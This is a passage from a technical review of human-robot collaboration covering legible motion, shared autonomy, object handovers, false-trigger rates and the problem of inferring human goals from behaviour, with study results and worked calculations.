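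Faster recognition didn't significantly shorten the time to finish the order. Some people identified the cup early, started collecting ingredients, and then looked back at the robot to check. Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible motion. They tended to rate it higher for fluency than predictable motion, but the difference wasn't significant, and they felt equally safe with both.

Participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, and some called the straighter path inefficient. But when 16 other people only had to say which motion they would have expected, they chose the predictable one about 70% of the time. People seem to find a movement natural when it makes their own job easier. Some read intentions into the functional motion, and one said the robot "tricked me".

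One participant noticed that the cups came in a repeating order and identified the cup almost immediately, even with functional motion. Workers who know the routine may therefore need little exaggeration. Getting used to a robot's movements may help less. *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a study in which 50 people watched example videos of a robot's movements. They found the movements more predictable afterwards, but still couldn't reliably identify them, especially the complex ones.

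Evidence that legible motion makes people more comfortable is mixed. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier studies in which it improved comfort, trust and perceived safety. But *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (Howell, Kolb and colleagues, 2023) found no significant effect on comfort. In that study, 40 students new to robots screwed nuts onto bolts while a robot arm removed blocks from the same table. Comfort depended on how much the arm's workspace overlapped with the student's.

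That study had only five students for each combination of speed, overlap and legibility, so it could have missed a modest effect. A screen also showed the students which bolt to work on, so they had less reason to care which block the robot was heading for. In the early rounds, students working with a legible robot paused more when it moved slowly than when it moved fast. Howell and colleagues suspect that the slow, indirect movement confused them.

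### Viewpoint, clutter and the list of goals

The basic legibility score ignores where the observer is. Someone across the table from the robot can easily see its hand swing wide of cup A, but someone sitting to the right of the cups mostly sees the hand come closer. A planner can project the path onto the observer's view and calculate the score from that view. According to *SLOT-V* (2022), this also lets the robot account for objects that block the view.

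*A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) compares ten ways of scoring legibility, taken from six papers. Researchers usually test a new method by comparing its best path with the best path from one older method. Wallkotter and colleagues instead filmed eight fixed movements towards three objects and made clips showing the first 25%, 50%, 75% or all of each movement. They asked 640 people to guess the target, then checked how well each method's scores agreed with the share of correct guesses.

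The correlations were mostly around 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Only one method did much better, and it uses people's guesses to calculate its score. Some correlations were negative because those methods penalise long paths. Longer clips show more of the path, which makes the target easier to guess, so these methods tended to give lower scores to the clips people found easier. Because longer clips are easier, a method could also achieve a positive correlation partly by measuring how much of the movement the clip showed.

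In a second test, 102 people watched two simulated movements from one of three angles. The angle affected how often they guessed correctly, but eight of the ten methods gave each movement the same score from every angle. Dragan and Srinivasa's score also ranked the straight path above the one that people found clearer. This is weak evidence against the score, because the test used only two movements and the researchers hadn't tuned any of the methods to their scenes.

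Among the methods that don't rely on people's guesses, one by Bodden and colleagues did best overall. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) then tested a version of it on a crowded table. They compared it with their own planner, which treats the target as pulling the robot's hand and the other objects as pushing it away. Forty people watched real Baxter robots reach for one of five objects in a row or one of 20 objects crowded together. The robot paused during each reach so they could guess the target.

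With five objects, the two planners did about equally well. With 20, people's guesses were further from the target for both planners, but significantly closer with the new planner than with Bodden's. A test with only a few objects therefore may not show which planner is better on a real workbench. Many participants wanted smoother or straighter movements, though some of their confusion came from the pauses.

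Even a clutter-aware planner needs to know which goals the observer has in mind. The observer may think the arm is about to return to its resting position or pick up a tool that the robot has not listed as a possible goal. A path that clearly rules out the other listed objects can still look as if it is heading towards something not on the list.

### Adjusting legibility to the scene

Exaggerated paths take longer, so a robot should use them only where they help. Some recent planners use diffusion models to generate paths with different amounts of exaggeration.

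*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot with a legibility setting that runs from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible), with 0 for predictable movement. The researchers generated a wide range of curved paths, scored each one for legibility, and trained a diffusion model to produce a path for any requested score. A second diffusion model turns the path into robot actions. At the highest setting, the system was about as legible as Legibility Diffuser, an earlier method that always aims for very legible paths. The new system reached its target every time.

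The scores depend on how close the hand is to each object along the path, not on its speed. All the tests were simulations with two blocks. Nobody watched the movements to guess the target, so it is unclear whether people would notice the difference between, say, settings of 0.5 and 1.

*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that chooses between two styles of movement. Its program draws an ellipse around the space between the robot's hand and the target. If another object lies inside the ellipse, the robot exaggerates its movement. Otherwise, it takes a short path. The researchers leave the original diffusion model unchanged and train small add-on networks, using the most legible fifth of the example movements for the exaggerated style and the most efficient fifth for the direct style.

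The table gives results for a simulated arm reaching for one of two blocks. Separation measures how far the robot's hand stays from the other block, especially early in the reach, and efficiency is higher for shorter paths. Both are scaled to the range found in the training data.

| Method | Separation, ambiguous scene | Efficiency, ambiguous scene | Efficiency, clear scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion model | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
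| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Jacquet Crétides and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

In ambiguous scenes, the new method produces less separation than Legibility Diffuser but a much shorter path. In clear scenes, its paths are the shortest of the three. But separation is only a stand-in for legibility, and Jacquet Crétides and colleagues leave tests with human observers to future work. On a real arm, the program took about five seconds to generate a movement, which is too slow for a robot that has to change its target in response to a person.

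### Showing the user what the robot has inferred

Legible motion can also show a person what goal the robot has inferred for them. In shared autonomy, a user steers a robot arm with a joystick while the arm infers the user's goal and helps them reach it. If a tissue box and a cup stand in nearly the same direction, the user can't tell from a straight movement which one the arm is helping them reach. They may keep steering when they could let go, or notice too late that the arm is heading for the wrong object.

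Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, address this by having the arm exaggerate its movement towards the goal it has inferred. Planning a whole path in advance wouldn't work, because the user may change direction at any moment. Their program instead scores each small action with the noisily rational model:

legibility of an action = log P(action | inferred goal) − log P(action | most confusable other goal)

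An action that fits both goals equally well scores zero, and one that is five times as likely for the tissue box as for the cup scores about 1.6. The program multiplies this score by a chosen weight, adds a score for how close the action brings the hand to the inferred goal, and picks the action with the highest total.

Twenty people tried it in a simple simulation with two targets close together. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and asked which target it had inferred. People answered correctly 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, barely above chance, compared with 96% with a medium legibility weight and 99% with a high one. They rated the collaboration no better with the high weight than with the medium one, and some found the high weight too assertive.

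In a second study, 15 people steered a real arm towards one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible assistance raised the average rating for how intuitive the robot was from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10. It reduced joystick effort by 27% but made trials 12% longer, up from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. If effort here means the average input at each moment, as in the simulation, total input fell by only about 18%.

Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Legible motion should make the mistake easier to see, but the system also takes more control as its confidence grows. When it is certain of the goal and close to it, the user's command counts for only 20% of the movement. If the user wants an object that isn't on the robot's list, the robot could move decisively towards a neighbouring one while the user struggles to redirect it. Zurek and colleagues' arm, by contrast, returns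 control to the user when none of its listed goals explains the user's commands well.

### Legible robots and forecasts of human movement

If people can tell sooner where a robot is going, they may hesitate less and change direction less often, which would make their own movements easier to forecast. This argument is reasonable, but none of the experiments above checked whether motion forecasts were more accurate for people working beside a legible robot. They measured people's guesses, timing, effort and opinions.

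*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) examines a related question about people and robots passing each other in a hallway. One of its hypotheses is that people accelerate less and take more regular paths around legible robots. A regular path should be easier to forecast, but walking past a robot in a hallway is quite different from reaching around one at a table.

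Some evidence suggests that legible motion could make people's movements harder to forecast, at least at first. People preparing tea sometimes paused to check on the robot after identifying the cup early, and students in Howell and colleagues' study paused more when a legible arm moved slowly. If a robot forecasts that a hand will keep moving at 1 m/s, a 0.3-second pause makes the forecast wrong by 30 cm.

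The layout of the table can also make people's goals clearer. *Improving Human Legibility in Collaborative Robot Tasks through Augmented Reality* (2023) proposes that the robot rearrange the workspace and project virtual obstacles into the person's view, so that the person's movements towards different goals look less alike. With β = 10, for example, the robot gives the correct cup a probability of 0.53 halfway through a straight reach if the two cups are 10 cm apart, and 0.92 if they are 60 cm apart.

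## Handing objects between people and robots

When a robot hands someone a wrench, each has to infer the other's intentions. The robot has to judge whether the person wants the wrench yet and where their hand will be. The person has to judge whether the arm is offering the wrench or only carrying it past, where it will stop, and when the gripper will let go. Because each reacts to the other, one mistake can cause another. If the person hesitates, the robot may pause. The person may then think the arm has finished moving and pull on the wrench before the gripper is ready to open.

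During a handover, the person and the robot have to hold the object at the same time, so the robot can't keep its protective separation distance throughout and has to rely on low speed and low force instead.

### What, when and where

*Toward Seamless Human–Robot Handovers* (Strabala, Lee and colleagues, 2013) describes a handover as two simultaneous processes. In the physical process, the partners approach, reach out and transfer the object. In the other, they agree on what to hand over, when, and where their hands will meet. When an assistant fetches something, the partners typically agree on the object before the approach, the timing before the reach, and the place during the reach.

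The steps of a handover can happen in different orders, and a robot that expects only one order will misread some ordinary handovers. A mechanic lying under a car holds out a hand and asks for a wrench, which sets where the handover will happen before the assistant has picked up the tool. Someone giving out flyers holds one out before the passer-by has agreed to take it. In a line of people passing buckets to a fire, the rhythm of the work sets the timing.

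In *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects*, Chen, Avula and colleagues (2025) note that most earlier handover methods assume someone has already chosen the object. In their system, the user looks at a screen showing the robot's camera image and asks aloud for an object. If the image shows two identical cups, the robot can't tell from the words which one the user wants, but it can tell from the direction of the user's gaze.

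### From the approach to the reach

Strabala and colleagues watched five pairs of people hand over household objects, 40 times per pair. One person fetched the objects for another, who was reading a magazine or packing a box. The givers carried the objects in both hands 66% of the time, although none was heavy, and then reached out with one hand. The researchers think the two-handed pose signals to the receiver that the giver isn't ready yet.

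Givers usually began to reach before they had stopped walking, but not if the receiver was looking elsewhere. In 58% of the handovers, the giver came close and moved the object to the receiver's hand. In 34%, the giver held it out while the two were still too far apart to touch, and the receiver reached out to meet it. In 7%, the receiver held out an open hand without looking, and the giver put the object into it.

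In a second study, Strabala and colleagues looked for cues that come before the reach. They filmed 27 pairs of people putting away groceries and packing a picnic basket, with about nine handovers per pair. They labelled each person's gaze and position ten times a second and trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict when a giver would reach out. The tree predicted 82% of the reaches in the test data.

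The tree came down to four conditions:

- In the last three seconds, the hand has not received anything, and neither person has put an object down for the other to pick up.
- The giver is holding an object and isn't facing away from the receiver.
- The giver turns to face the receiver, who is looking towards the giver.
- The giver is looking at the object or at the receiver.

When all four cues were present, a handover with that hand followed 89% of the time. This figure is not the share of handovers that the cues predict, because some givers held the object out with no earlier signal, and these cases caused most of the tree's errors. Eye contact wasn't necessary, and people started reaching from up to 3.5 metres apart. The researchers labelled gaze by hand from the videos, so a robot that has to estimate it from a camera would probably do worse.

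### How a robot shows that it is offering something

Fifty people looked at pictures of the robot HERB holding a bottle in 15 different poses and chose the action each one showed. They most often chose "handing over" for just four poses, the only ones with an extended arm. In the clearest pose, which 92% of people recognised as an offer, the robot also tilted the bottle towards the receiver and kept its hand on the far side of it.

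The robot's pose before the offer also matters. In another experiment, HERB brought drinks to 24 people, carrying each drink in a pose that was either clearly different from its offering pose or similar to it. People waited significantly less when the poses clearly differed. When the poses were similar, they sometimes tried to take the drink before the robot was ready. The contrast helps people tell when the robot is offering the drink, much as a wide path helps them tell which target it is moving toward.

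Robots can also use gaze. In *Meet Me Where I'm Gazing*, Moon and colleagues studied how a robot's gaze affects handover timing by drawing the person's attention to where the robot is looking. *Object Handovers*, a 2020 review by Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, reports that people reach for the object sooner and find the exchange more natural when the robot uses gaze. But the person has to notice the robot's gaze, and people mostly watch its hand during a handover.

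### Grip force and release

Once both partners hold the object, they coordinate mainly through force. Suppose a two-fingered gripper holds a wrench weighing 0.5 kg, which pulls down with 4.9 newtons. The grip relies on friction at both fingers, so each finger must press with at least

load ÷ (2 × friction coefficient)

With an assumed friction coefficient of 0.5, the robot needs a grip force of at least 4.9 newtons to hold the object. This minimum falls to 2.45 newtons when the person takes half the weight, and to zero when they take all of it.

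People handing over an object adjust their grip to the load they are supporting and add a safety margin. Ortenzi and colleagues describe experiments in which grip force rose and fell in proportion to the load, except when one partner was supporting very little of it. The receiver therefore controls the timing by taking the weight, while the giver keeps the object from falling. A robot giver can measure the load on its wrist or fingers and loosen its grip as the load falls.

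This rule can fail if someone bumps the wrench from below. The bump also takes weight off the gripper, which may then open with nobody holding the wrench. One group that Ortenzi and colleagues cite used machine learning to tell pulls from pushes, accidental bumps and steady holds. Sight also helps human givers, who release faster when the receiver's hand approaches faster and notice a falling object mainly by seeing it.

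If the robot lets go too late, the person has to pull against it. When the robot takes the object from a person, pulling its arm back quickly also increases the forces between them, perhaps because the person doesn't have time to let go.

### Holding on deliberately

A late release can also be useful. Admoni, Dragan and colleagues, in *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers Improve Compliance With Gaze Communication*, had HERB hand coloured blocks to 32 people, who chose whether to put each one in a yellow box or a blue box. The researchers told them that HERB's head would move and that HERB might suggest how to sort the blocks, but not that the head movements were the suggestions. When a person grasped a block, HERB turned its head towards one of the boxes, which took one second. It let go as the turn began for half the participants, and held on until the turn ended for the other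 half. Between people, the whole transfer takes about half a second, so a one-second delay is easy to feel.

The most telling block was 70% one colour and 30% the other, and HERB looked at the box for the minority colour.

| | No delay | One-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the suggestion | 19% | 63% |
| Realised that HERB was making suggestions | 38% | 75% |
| Total time spent looking at HERB's head | 25 s | 51 s |

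Attention explains only part of the effect. Among the 18 people who realised that HERB was making suggestions, 33% followed this one when there was no delay and 83% when there was. Admoni and colleagues suggest that the delay may have seemed deliberate, which made people take the suggestion more seriously. At the cart table, a delay would help if the robot knows where a part belongs, but it could also lead people to follow a wrong suggestion.

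Eye contact before the suggestion made no significant difference, perhaps because HERB's head is just a platform with cameras. A few participants reacted to the delay by concentrating on pulling the block free. If a robot gave no other signal, people might think the same delay was a fault.

### Matching the other person's pace

In a series of handovers, the giver also has to decide when to offer the next object. In *Adaptive Coordination Strategies for Human-Robot Handovers*, Huang, Cakmak and Mutlu watched eight pairs of people unload a dish rack, with one person passing the dishes and the other putting them on a shelf. In one version, the receiver also had to match patterns on the dishes to places on the shelf, which slowed them down.

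The givers adapted by slowing down and then stopping if necessary. In 96 handovers with the extra task, they waited 79 times. While waiting, they most often held the next dish close to their body, and held it out to the receiver only three times.

Huang and colleagues programmed a robot arm to do the same. A depth camera tracked the receiver's hand and body. The program compared each measurement with labelled measurements from the human pairs and used the most common label among the 35 most similar to infer what the person was doing, such as taking a dish or putting it away. In tests on pairs left out of the training data, it was correct about 85% of the time. The robot slowed down or waited if the person spent more than 1.36 seconds bringing the dish in or shelving it, which was the average time when people had no extra task.

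Twenty-four people then worked with three versions of the robot. The proactive version fetched and held out the next dish immediately, whatever the person was doing. The reactive version waited until the person had finished. The adaptive version slowed down and waited as human givers did. In half the rounds, people also had to solve an arithmetic problem to find out where each dish belonged.

Without the arithmetic, the three versions did equally well. With it, they differed:

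| | Team speed | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | Fastest | Lowest |
| Adaptive | In between | High |
| Reactive | Slowest | High |

The ratings covered fluency, intelligence, awareness and patience. People rated the proactive robot as less fluent even though both they and the robot spent less time idle. One participant found it stressful to be offered another plate while still working on the last problem, and another called the reactive robot "almost too slow". Huang and colleagues point out that people doing chores at home may prefer their own pace to the fastest one.

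The proactive robot here acted early every time, without inferring anything about the person. The result shows the drawback of ignoring the receiver rather than a dislike of anticipation. It therefore doesn't contradict Hoffman and Breazeal's finding that people liked an anticipating robot.

### People giving objects to robots

A robot receiving an object must recognise the offer and decide when to reach. Strabala and colleagues tested this with five people who handed objects to the robot HERB while doing a computer task. One version of HERB planned a path to the object and then followed it, while the other tracked the object continuously and slowed down as it got close. HERB completed 83% of the 70 handovers. The tracking version took an average of 8.5 seconds from detecting the offer to grasping the object, nearly twice as fast as the planning version. The planning version also sometimes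 reached too far and pushed the person's hand back.

People generally want the robot to start reaching early. In *Understanding Preferred Robot Reaction Times for Human-Robot Handovers*, Leusmann, Felder and colleagues trained a small neural network on 1,200 handovers between people and used it to control when a robot arm began reaching for a bottle. Twenty people tried five timings and preferred an early one, about 3.4 seconds after a chime told them to begin. That figure includes the time they took to pick up the bottle, so it isn't the robot's delay in reacting to their reach, and it applies to an arm limited to 0.5 m/s. The robot played another sound when it closed its gripper, because people were unsure when it would take hold without one.

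A robot that starts early is more likely to respond to an offer that nobody made. For example, it may reach for a cup that someone lifted to drink from, or a box that someone is moving out of the way. An action based on an intention the person did not have is called a false trigger.

Sun, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-D Video Generation for Improving Human-to-Robot Object Handover Prediction*, tried to prevent this with a score based on gaze and movement. They trained their system on Hand2Bot, a set of 5,000 short videos with depth measurements. A camera recorded 2,125 of them, and a video generator produced the rest. In about a fifth of the videos, the person moves an object without intending to hand it over. The score is

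score = σ(1.0 × gaze + 2.5 × approach speed)

Gaze is the system's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the person is looking where someone making a handover would look. Approach speed is the object's speed towards the robot, in metres per second. The standard function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The robot reaches out when the score gets to 0.80.

For that, the sum in brackets has to be at least 1.39. Gaze adds at most 1.0, so even with the maximum gaze score, the object has to approach at about 0.15 m/s or more. But an approach speed of about 0.55 m/s is enough with a gaze score of zero, and a quick reach can be faster than that. By this formula, a worker who swings a screwdriver towards the robot while looking elsewhere could set it off.

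Still, gaze was the more useful cue in a test on recorded videos:

| Cues used | Accuracy | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73% | 95.5% |
| Object movement only | 78% | 77.3% |
| Gaze only | 86% | 31.8% |
| Both | 90% | 13.6% |

The false-positive rates fit a set of just 22 videos without a handover, in which case 13.6% would be three of them.

### Two false triggers in thirty

Sun and colleagues also tested the system on a real robot arm. The arm started to reach in 54 of 60 intended handovers, including 7 of 10 with objects that weren't in the training data. In 30 trials with unrelated movements, it reached out twice, compared with 25 times without the score.

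That is clearly an improvement, but the remaining rate is very uncertain. If the trials were independent, 2 out of 30 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 22%. If a worker made 100 unrelated movements with objects in an hour, the robot might reach out by mistake anywhere from about once to 22 times. The trials may not have been independent, because several could have come from the same person, and Sun and colleagues don't state how many people took part. They also didn't ask participants how the robot's behaviour felt.

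The 54 successes were judged only on whether the robot started to reach at the right time. Some attempts failed afterwards because the gripper couldn't hold an oddly shaped object.

### When the giver changes their mind

The score in Sun and colleagues' system can never fall. At each moment, the program keeps whichever is higher, the new score or the previous one:

kept score = the larger of (previous kept score, new score)

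Sun and colleagues did this so that the robot wouldn't switch back and forth if it briefly lost sight of the person's eyes. The rule prevents the score from dropping below 0.80 once it gets there, but it doesn't affect when the robot starts. The kept score first reaches 0.80 when the new score does, so a single bad measurement can still start a reach.

If a person at the cart table offers the robot a wrench, then notices a loose bolt, looks away and pulls the wrench back, the new score falls but the kept score stays above 0.80. The drop therefore doesn't make the robot stop reaching, and it may follow the wrench towards the person's body. The reported trials included only clear handovers and unrelated movements, so they don't show what the robot would do if someone withdrew an offer.

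The methods for tracking changing goals could handle this, because they always leave some probability that the person has switched goals. A simpler solution would be a second, lower threshold. The robot would start to reach at 0.80 and draw back if the score stayed below, say, 0.60 for a few tenths of a second. A brief loss of gaze would then not interrupt the reach, and a person who changed their mind could still stop the robot.

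### Robots giving objects to people

When the robot is the giver, it has to choose how to hold the object and present it. Researchers have found it hard to compare methods for this, because each group used its own objects and volunteers. Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues (2026), in *R2HandoverSim*, built a simulation with 16 objects and a standard test. A handover succeeds if it passes these checks:

- The arm can reach the planned position without a collision.
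- Part of the object ends up inside a ball with a radius of 10 cm, centred 12 cm in front of the person's palm.
- The object fits in the gripper, which opens to 85 mm.
- The gripper doesn't cover the part the person needs to hold, for objects such as screwdrivers where this matters.
- The robot doesn't touch the person's hand.

They then tested four methods on a real robot arm with 30 participants. Each person received five objects with each method, for 600 handovers in total, and rated each method's safety from 1 to 5.

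| Method | Success in simulation | Success with people | Touched the simulated hand | Perceived safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-Handover | 67.9% | 73.3% | 6.3% | 3.7 |
| Contact-Handover | 66.2% | 56.7% | 3.6% | 2.4 |
| FC-Handover | 59.6% | 63.3% | 6.6% | 2.9 |
| Handover-VA | 51.9% | 60.0% | 10.2% | 2.8 |

Intent-Handover performed best both in simulation and with people. It uses a written instruction to generate a likely human grasp, then chooses a robot grasp that leaves room for it. Contact-Handover came second in simulation but last with people. It predicts which parts of an object people touch, and Zhang and colleagues think that noise in the real camera data disrupted these predictions. The mix of objects also explains a little of the drop. Objects that need a particular orientation made up half of the simulation average but three fifths of the real handovers. With the real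 handovers' mix, Contact-Handover's simulated score would have been 64.0%.

The other three methods did better with people than in simulation. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the participants, who turned their wrists and changed their approach to suit the object. The simulated hand never moves. A handover to a real person can therefore succeed partly because the person adjusted to a poor offer from the robot.

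Contact-Handover touched the simulated hand least often, but people rated it the least safe. Its gripper sometimes covered the part of the object they wanted to hold, so they had to reach around it, and objects sometimes slipped. The simulation also checked for contact last, so it didn't count contact in handovers that had already failed another check.

### Inferring how someone will use the object

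The best way to present a tool depends on what the person will do with it and how they like to hold it. *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (Scheidemann, Tulbure and colleagues, 2026) presents GENESIS-Handover, a system that infers the grip from the person's hand. Someone first tells the robot the object and the task, such as "screwdriver, screw". An image generator then produces pictures of a hand using that object in different ways, and the system works out where the hand is relative to the object in each picture.

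When the handover begins, the robot's camera records the shape of the person's hand. For each picture, the program adds up the squared distances between matching finger joints:

mismatch = Σ ‖joint in the person's hand − joint in the pictured hand‖²

The robot chooses the picture with the smallest mismatch and presents the object to suit the grip it shows. As the person's hand moves, the robot follows it but keeps the same chosen grip.

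Twelve people tested the system by taking a mug, ladle, screwdriver, hammer and paintbrush from a four-legged robot with an arm. They also tested an earlier method, AFT-Handover, that presents objects by fixed rules. Someone who didn't know which method was in use judged from video how much each person had to adjust the object before using it.

| | GENESIS-Handover | AFT-Handover |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 16 | 6 |
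| Small adjustment | 30 | 28 |
| Large adjustment | 11 | 21 |
| Failure | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 60 |

Ten of the 12 participants thought the new system understood the task better, and eight preferred it overall. The preference may be weaker because people adapt to a robot without noticing, at least in a short trial.

The robot inferred how the person would grip the object, but not what task they would use it for. If the instruction is "hammer" and the person wants to pull out a nail, all the pictures show the wrong use. To limit computing time, the robot chose between only two pictures in these handovers. Scheidemann and colleagues later tested the choice with ten pictures per object, using recordings from the study and 25 extra handovers. The hand was visible at the start in only 37 of the 85 handovers. In those, the program picked the best available picture about half the time, but never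 for the mug. People may hold a mug by the handle or around the body, and an open hand reaching for it doesn't show which they will choose.

The choice also stays fixed if the person changes their grip. Hands changed shape noticeably in 27% of the handovers, mostly just before the grasp, when the camera often couldn't see them. Scheidemann and colleagues therefore expect little benefit from choosing again during the reach.

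### What success rates leave out

GENESIS-Handover succeeded in 95% of handovers and AFT-Handover in 92%, counting any handover that didn't fail as a success. The main difference, which these rates don't show, is that 16 handovers needed no adjustment with one method and only 6 with the other. The rates also don't measure the quality of the release. Participants often reported being unsure when GENESIS-Handover's gripper would let go, and the system had no explicit rule or signal for releasing the object.

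Ortenzi and colleagues recommend measuring time, forces, fluency and people's opinions as well as the success rate, because the success rate doesn't show why handovers fail. They also found that most experiments used only one type of object, and that few gave the person anything to do with it afterwards. A person with nothing else to do can watch the robot closely and make up for its mistakes.

*Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied handovers within a longer task. Twenty people each spent about an hour building and painting a wooden birdhouse while a robot brought materials and took them away. A hidden operator controlled the robot, and the researchers trained neural networks to copy the operator's decisions, using the participants' upper-body movements as input.

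The networks were right at least 98% of the time about when to approach, reach out and withdraw. But the training labels counted as correct any moment in the five seconds before the operator acted, so the figure doesn't show that the networks could time a release to a fraction of a second. They were right 74% to 79% of the time about whether to hold the object to the left, in the middle or to the right. The operator had chosen the middle in 65% of cases, so the networks did only 9 to 14 percentage points better than always choosing the middle would have. Tian and colleagues think the networks lacked information that the operator used, such as the objects on the desk and each person's preferences.

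## What misread movements show about modelling human goals

An AI system meant to help people needs a model of what they want, and that model is grounded only if it rests on evidence that could prove it wrong. Workspace robots get such evidence quickly, because a reach ends within about a second and shows which object the person wanted. They still misread people in four main ways.

| Failure | Example at the cart table | Evidence that could reveal it |
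|---|---|---|
| The true goal isn't on the robot's list | The person reaches for a coffee cup, and the robot expects an axle or a wheel | The movement fits every listed goal badly |
| One movement fits several pairs of goal and degree of rationality | A crooked path could be a clumsy reach for a wheel or a careful reach for something else | Knowledge from outside the movement, such as how well this person usually reaches |
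| The person changes because of the robot | The person holds back because the arm moved first, and the robot infers that they don't want the part | The same person's behaviour when the robot acts differently |
| The people in the training data differ from the people present | A network trained on right-handed people forecasts a left-handed worker's reach | Error rates for each person instead of an average |

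### Corrections that fit no known goal

A robot can treat a low β as a sign that its list of goals is incomplete. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to a robot arm that people correct by pushing it, in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. The robot has a short list of features that people might care about, such as the height of its hand above the table, and it learns from each push how much weight to give them. If someone pushes the arm down, the robot learns to keep its hand closer to the table.

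But a push that straightens a tilted cup also moves the hand up or down a little. If the list doesn't include the cup's angle, the robot learns something about height that the person never meant to teach. To prevent this, the program calculates the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. It then estimates β with the same kind of formula as Zurek and colleagues, but uses the person's extra effort instead of a path's extra cost. Effort is the squared size of the push, and ten times as much extra effort gives a tenth of the β. The program converts β into a probability that the correction concerns a known feature, and learns less from the correction when that probability is lower.

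Twelve people tried this method on a real robot arm carrying a cup. When they corrected something the robot had no feature for, its later movements were significantly closer to the desired ones than with a fixed β. When the robot did have the feature, the two methods performed about equally well. Participants noticed less unwanted learning, but they didn't rate the robot as better at the task or at understanding them, probably because ignoring a correction doesn't teach the robot what the person wanted.

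The method can fail when an unknown goal resembles a known one, as with the unlisted object beside cup B. In another test, 12 people guided the arm, which held a cup of coffee, past a laptop while keeping the cup away from their bodies. The robot had a feature for distance from the laptop but none for distance from the person. In one layout, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. Including other people's paths, which ignored the laptop, lowered the robot's confidence.

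Adding features makes a missing goal less likely but harder to detect, because some combination of features will fit almost any single correction. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem that only more, and more varied, input can solve. Their method also can't distinguish a missing goal from a noisily rational model that describes the person badly. When they asked people to keep the cup close to the table, the best path under the robot's formula dropped to the table at once. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration left the robot unsure of the goal even though it was on the robot's list.

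### Goals and irrationality

In the noisily rational model, β and an action's score, Q, affect behaviour only through their product, β × Q. Suppose one person wants cup B and has a β of 10. A second person wants to avoid cup B, which reverses the sign of every score, but reliably acts against that goal, which gives them a β of −10. Since (−10) × (−Q) = 10 × Q, the two make the same movements with the same probabilities. Researchers rule out the second person by requiring β to be zero or more, a sensible assumption that no recording of movements could establish.

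Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function, R, which scores what the person wants, and a planner, p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases:

behaviour = p(R)

Even an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation can't recover the person's reward function, R. More observation can't help, because every possible R is consistent with that behaviour when paired with some planner, such as one that ignores R and just produces it. Whatever a machine then does for the person, the loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

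Scientists often deal with competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. By that measure, these absurd explanations do very well:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and does it perfectly.
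- The person wants to avoid doing what they do, and always picks the worst option.

Each account is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function takes very little extra code, so a sensible account of someone's goals and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones. It has to specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple recipe for separating goals from biases. But a long explanation can still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour, and the sensible account might be the shortest if behaviour really does come from something like goals and biases. Even then,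 it would be only a few symbols shorter than its opposite, and the choice of programming language could reverse that.

### What modest assumptions recover

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring goals. People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable. A machine needs such assumptions too and can't get them from observed behaviour alone.

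Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a few assumptions help. They simulated people moving around a grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation or misjudged risks, and each type came with and without random noise. A neural network inferred the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers then had a perfect planner act on the inferred rewards and measured what share of the maximum reward it collected.

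| What the network assumed | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how competent the person is | 2.6% |
| The person always acts optimally | 67.0% |
| The person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| The person is close to optimal, with the details learned from the data | 86.4% |
| The true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations | 89.5% |

The assumption that people are close to optimal was true of most of the simulated people, so the table shows how much the assumption helps when it is correct. The methods that learned the planner also assumed that a person plans the same way in every task. Using a network reduced accuracy somewhat. For a person who planned perfectly, an exact calculation recovered 98% of the reward, while the learned planners recovered less than 90%.

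It is safe to assume that people move near-optimally when they reach for something, because most adults can put their hand where they want it. The assumption is less safe for longer plans. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A system that assumes good planning could infer that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines, when the student only underestimated the work.

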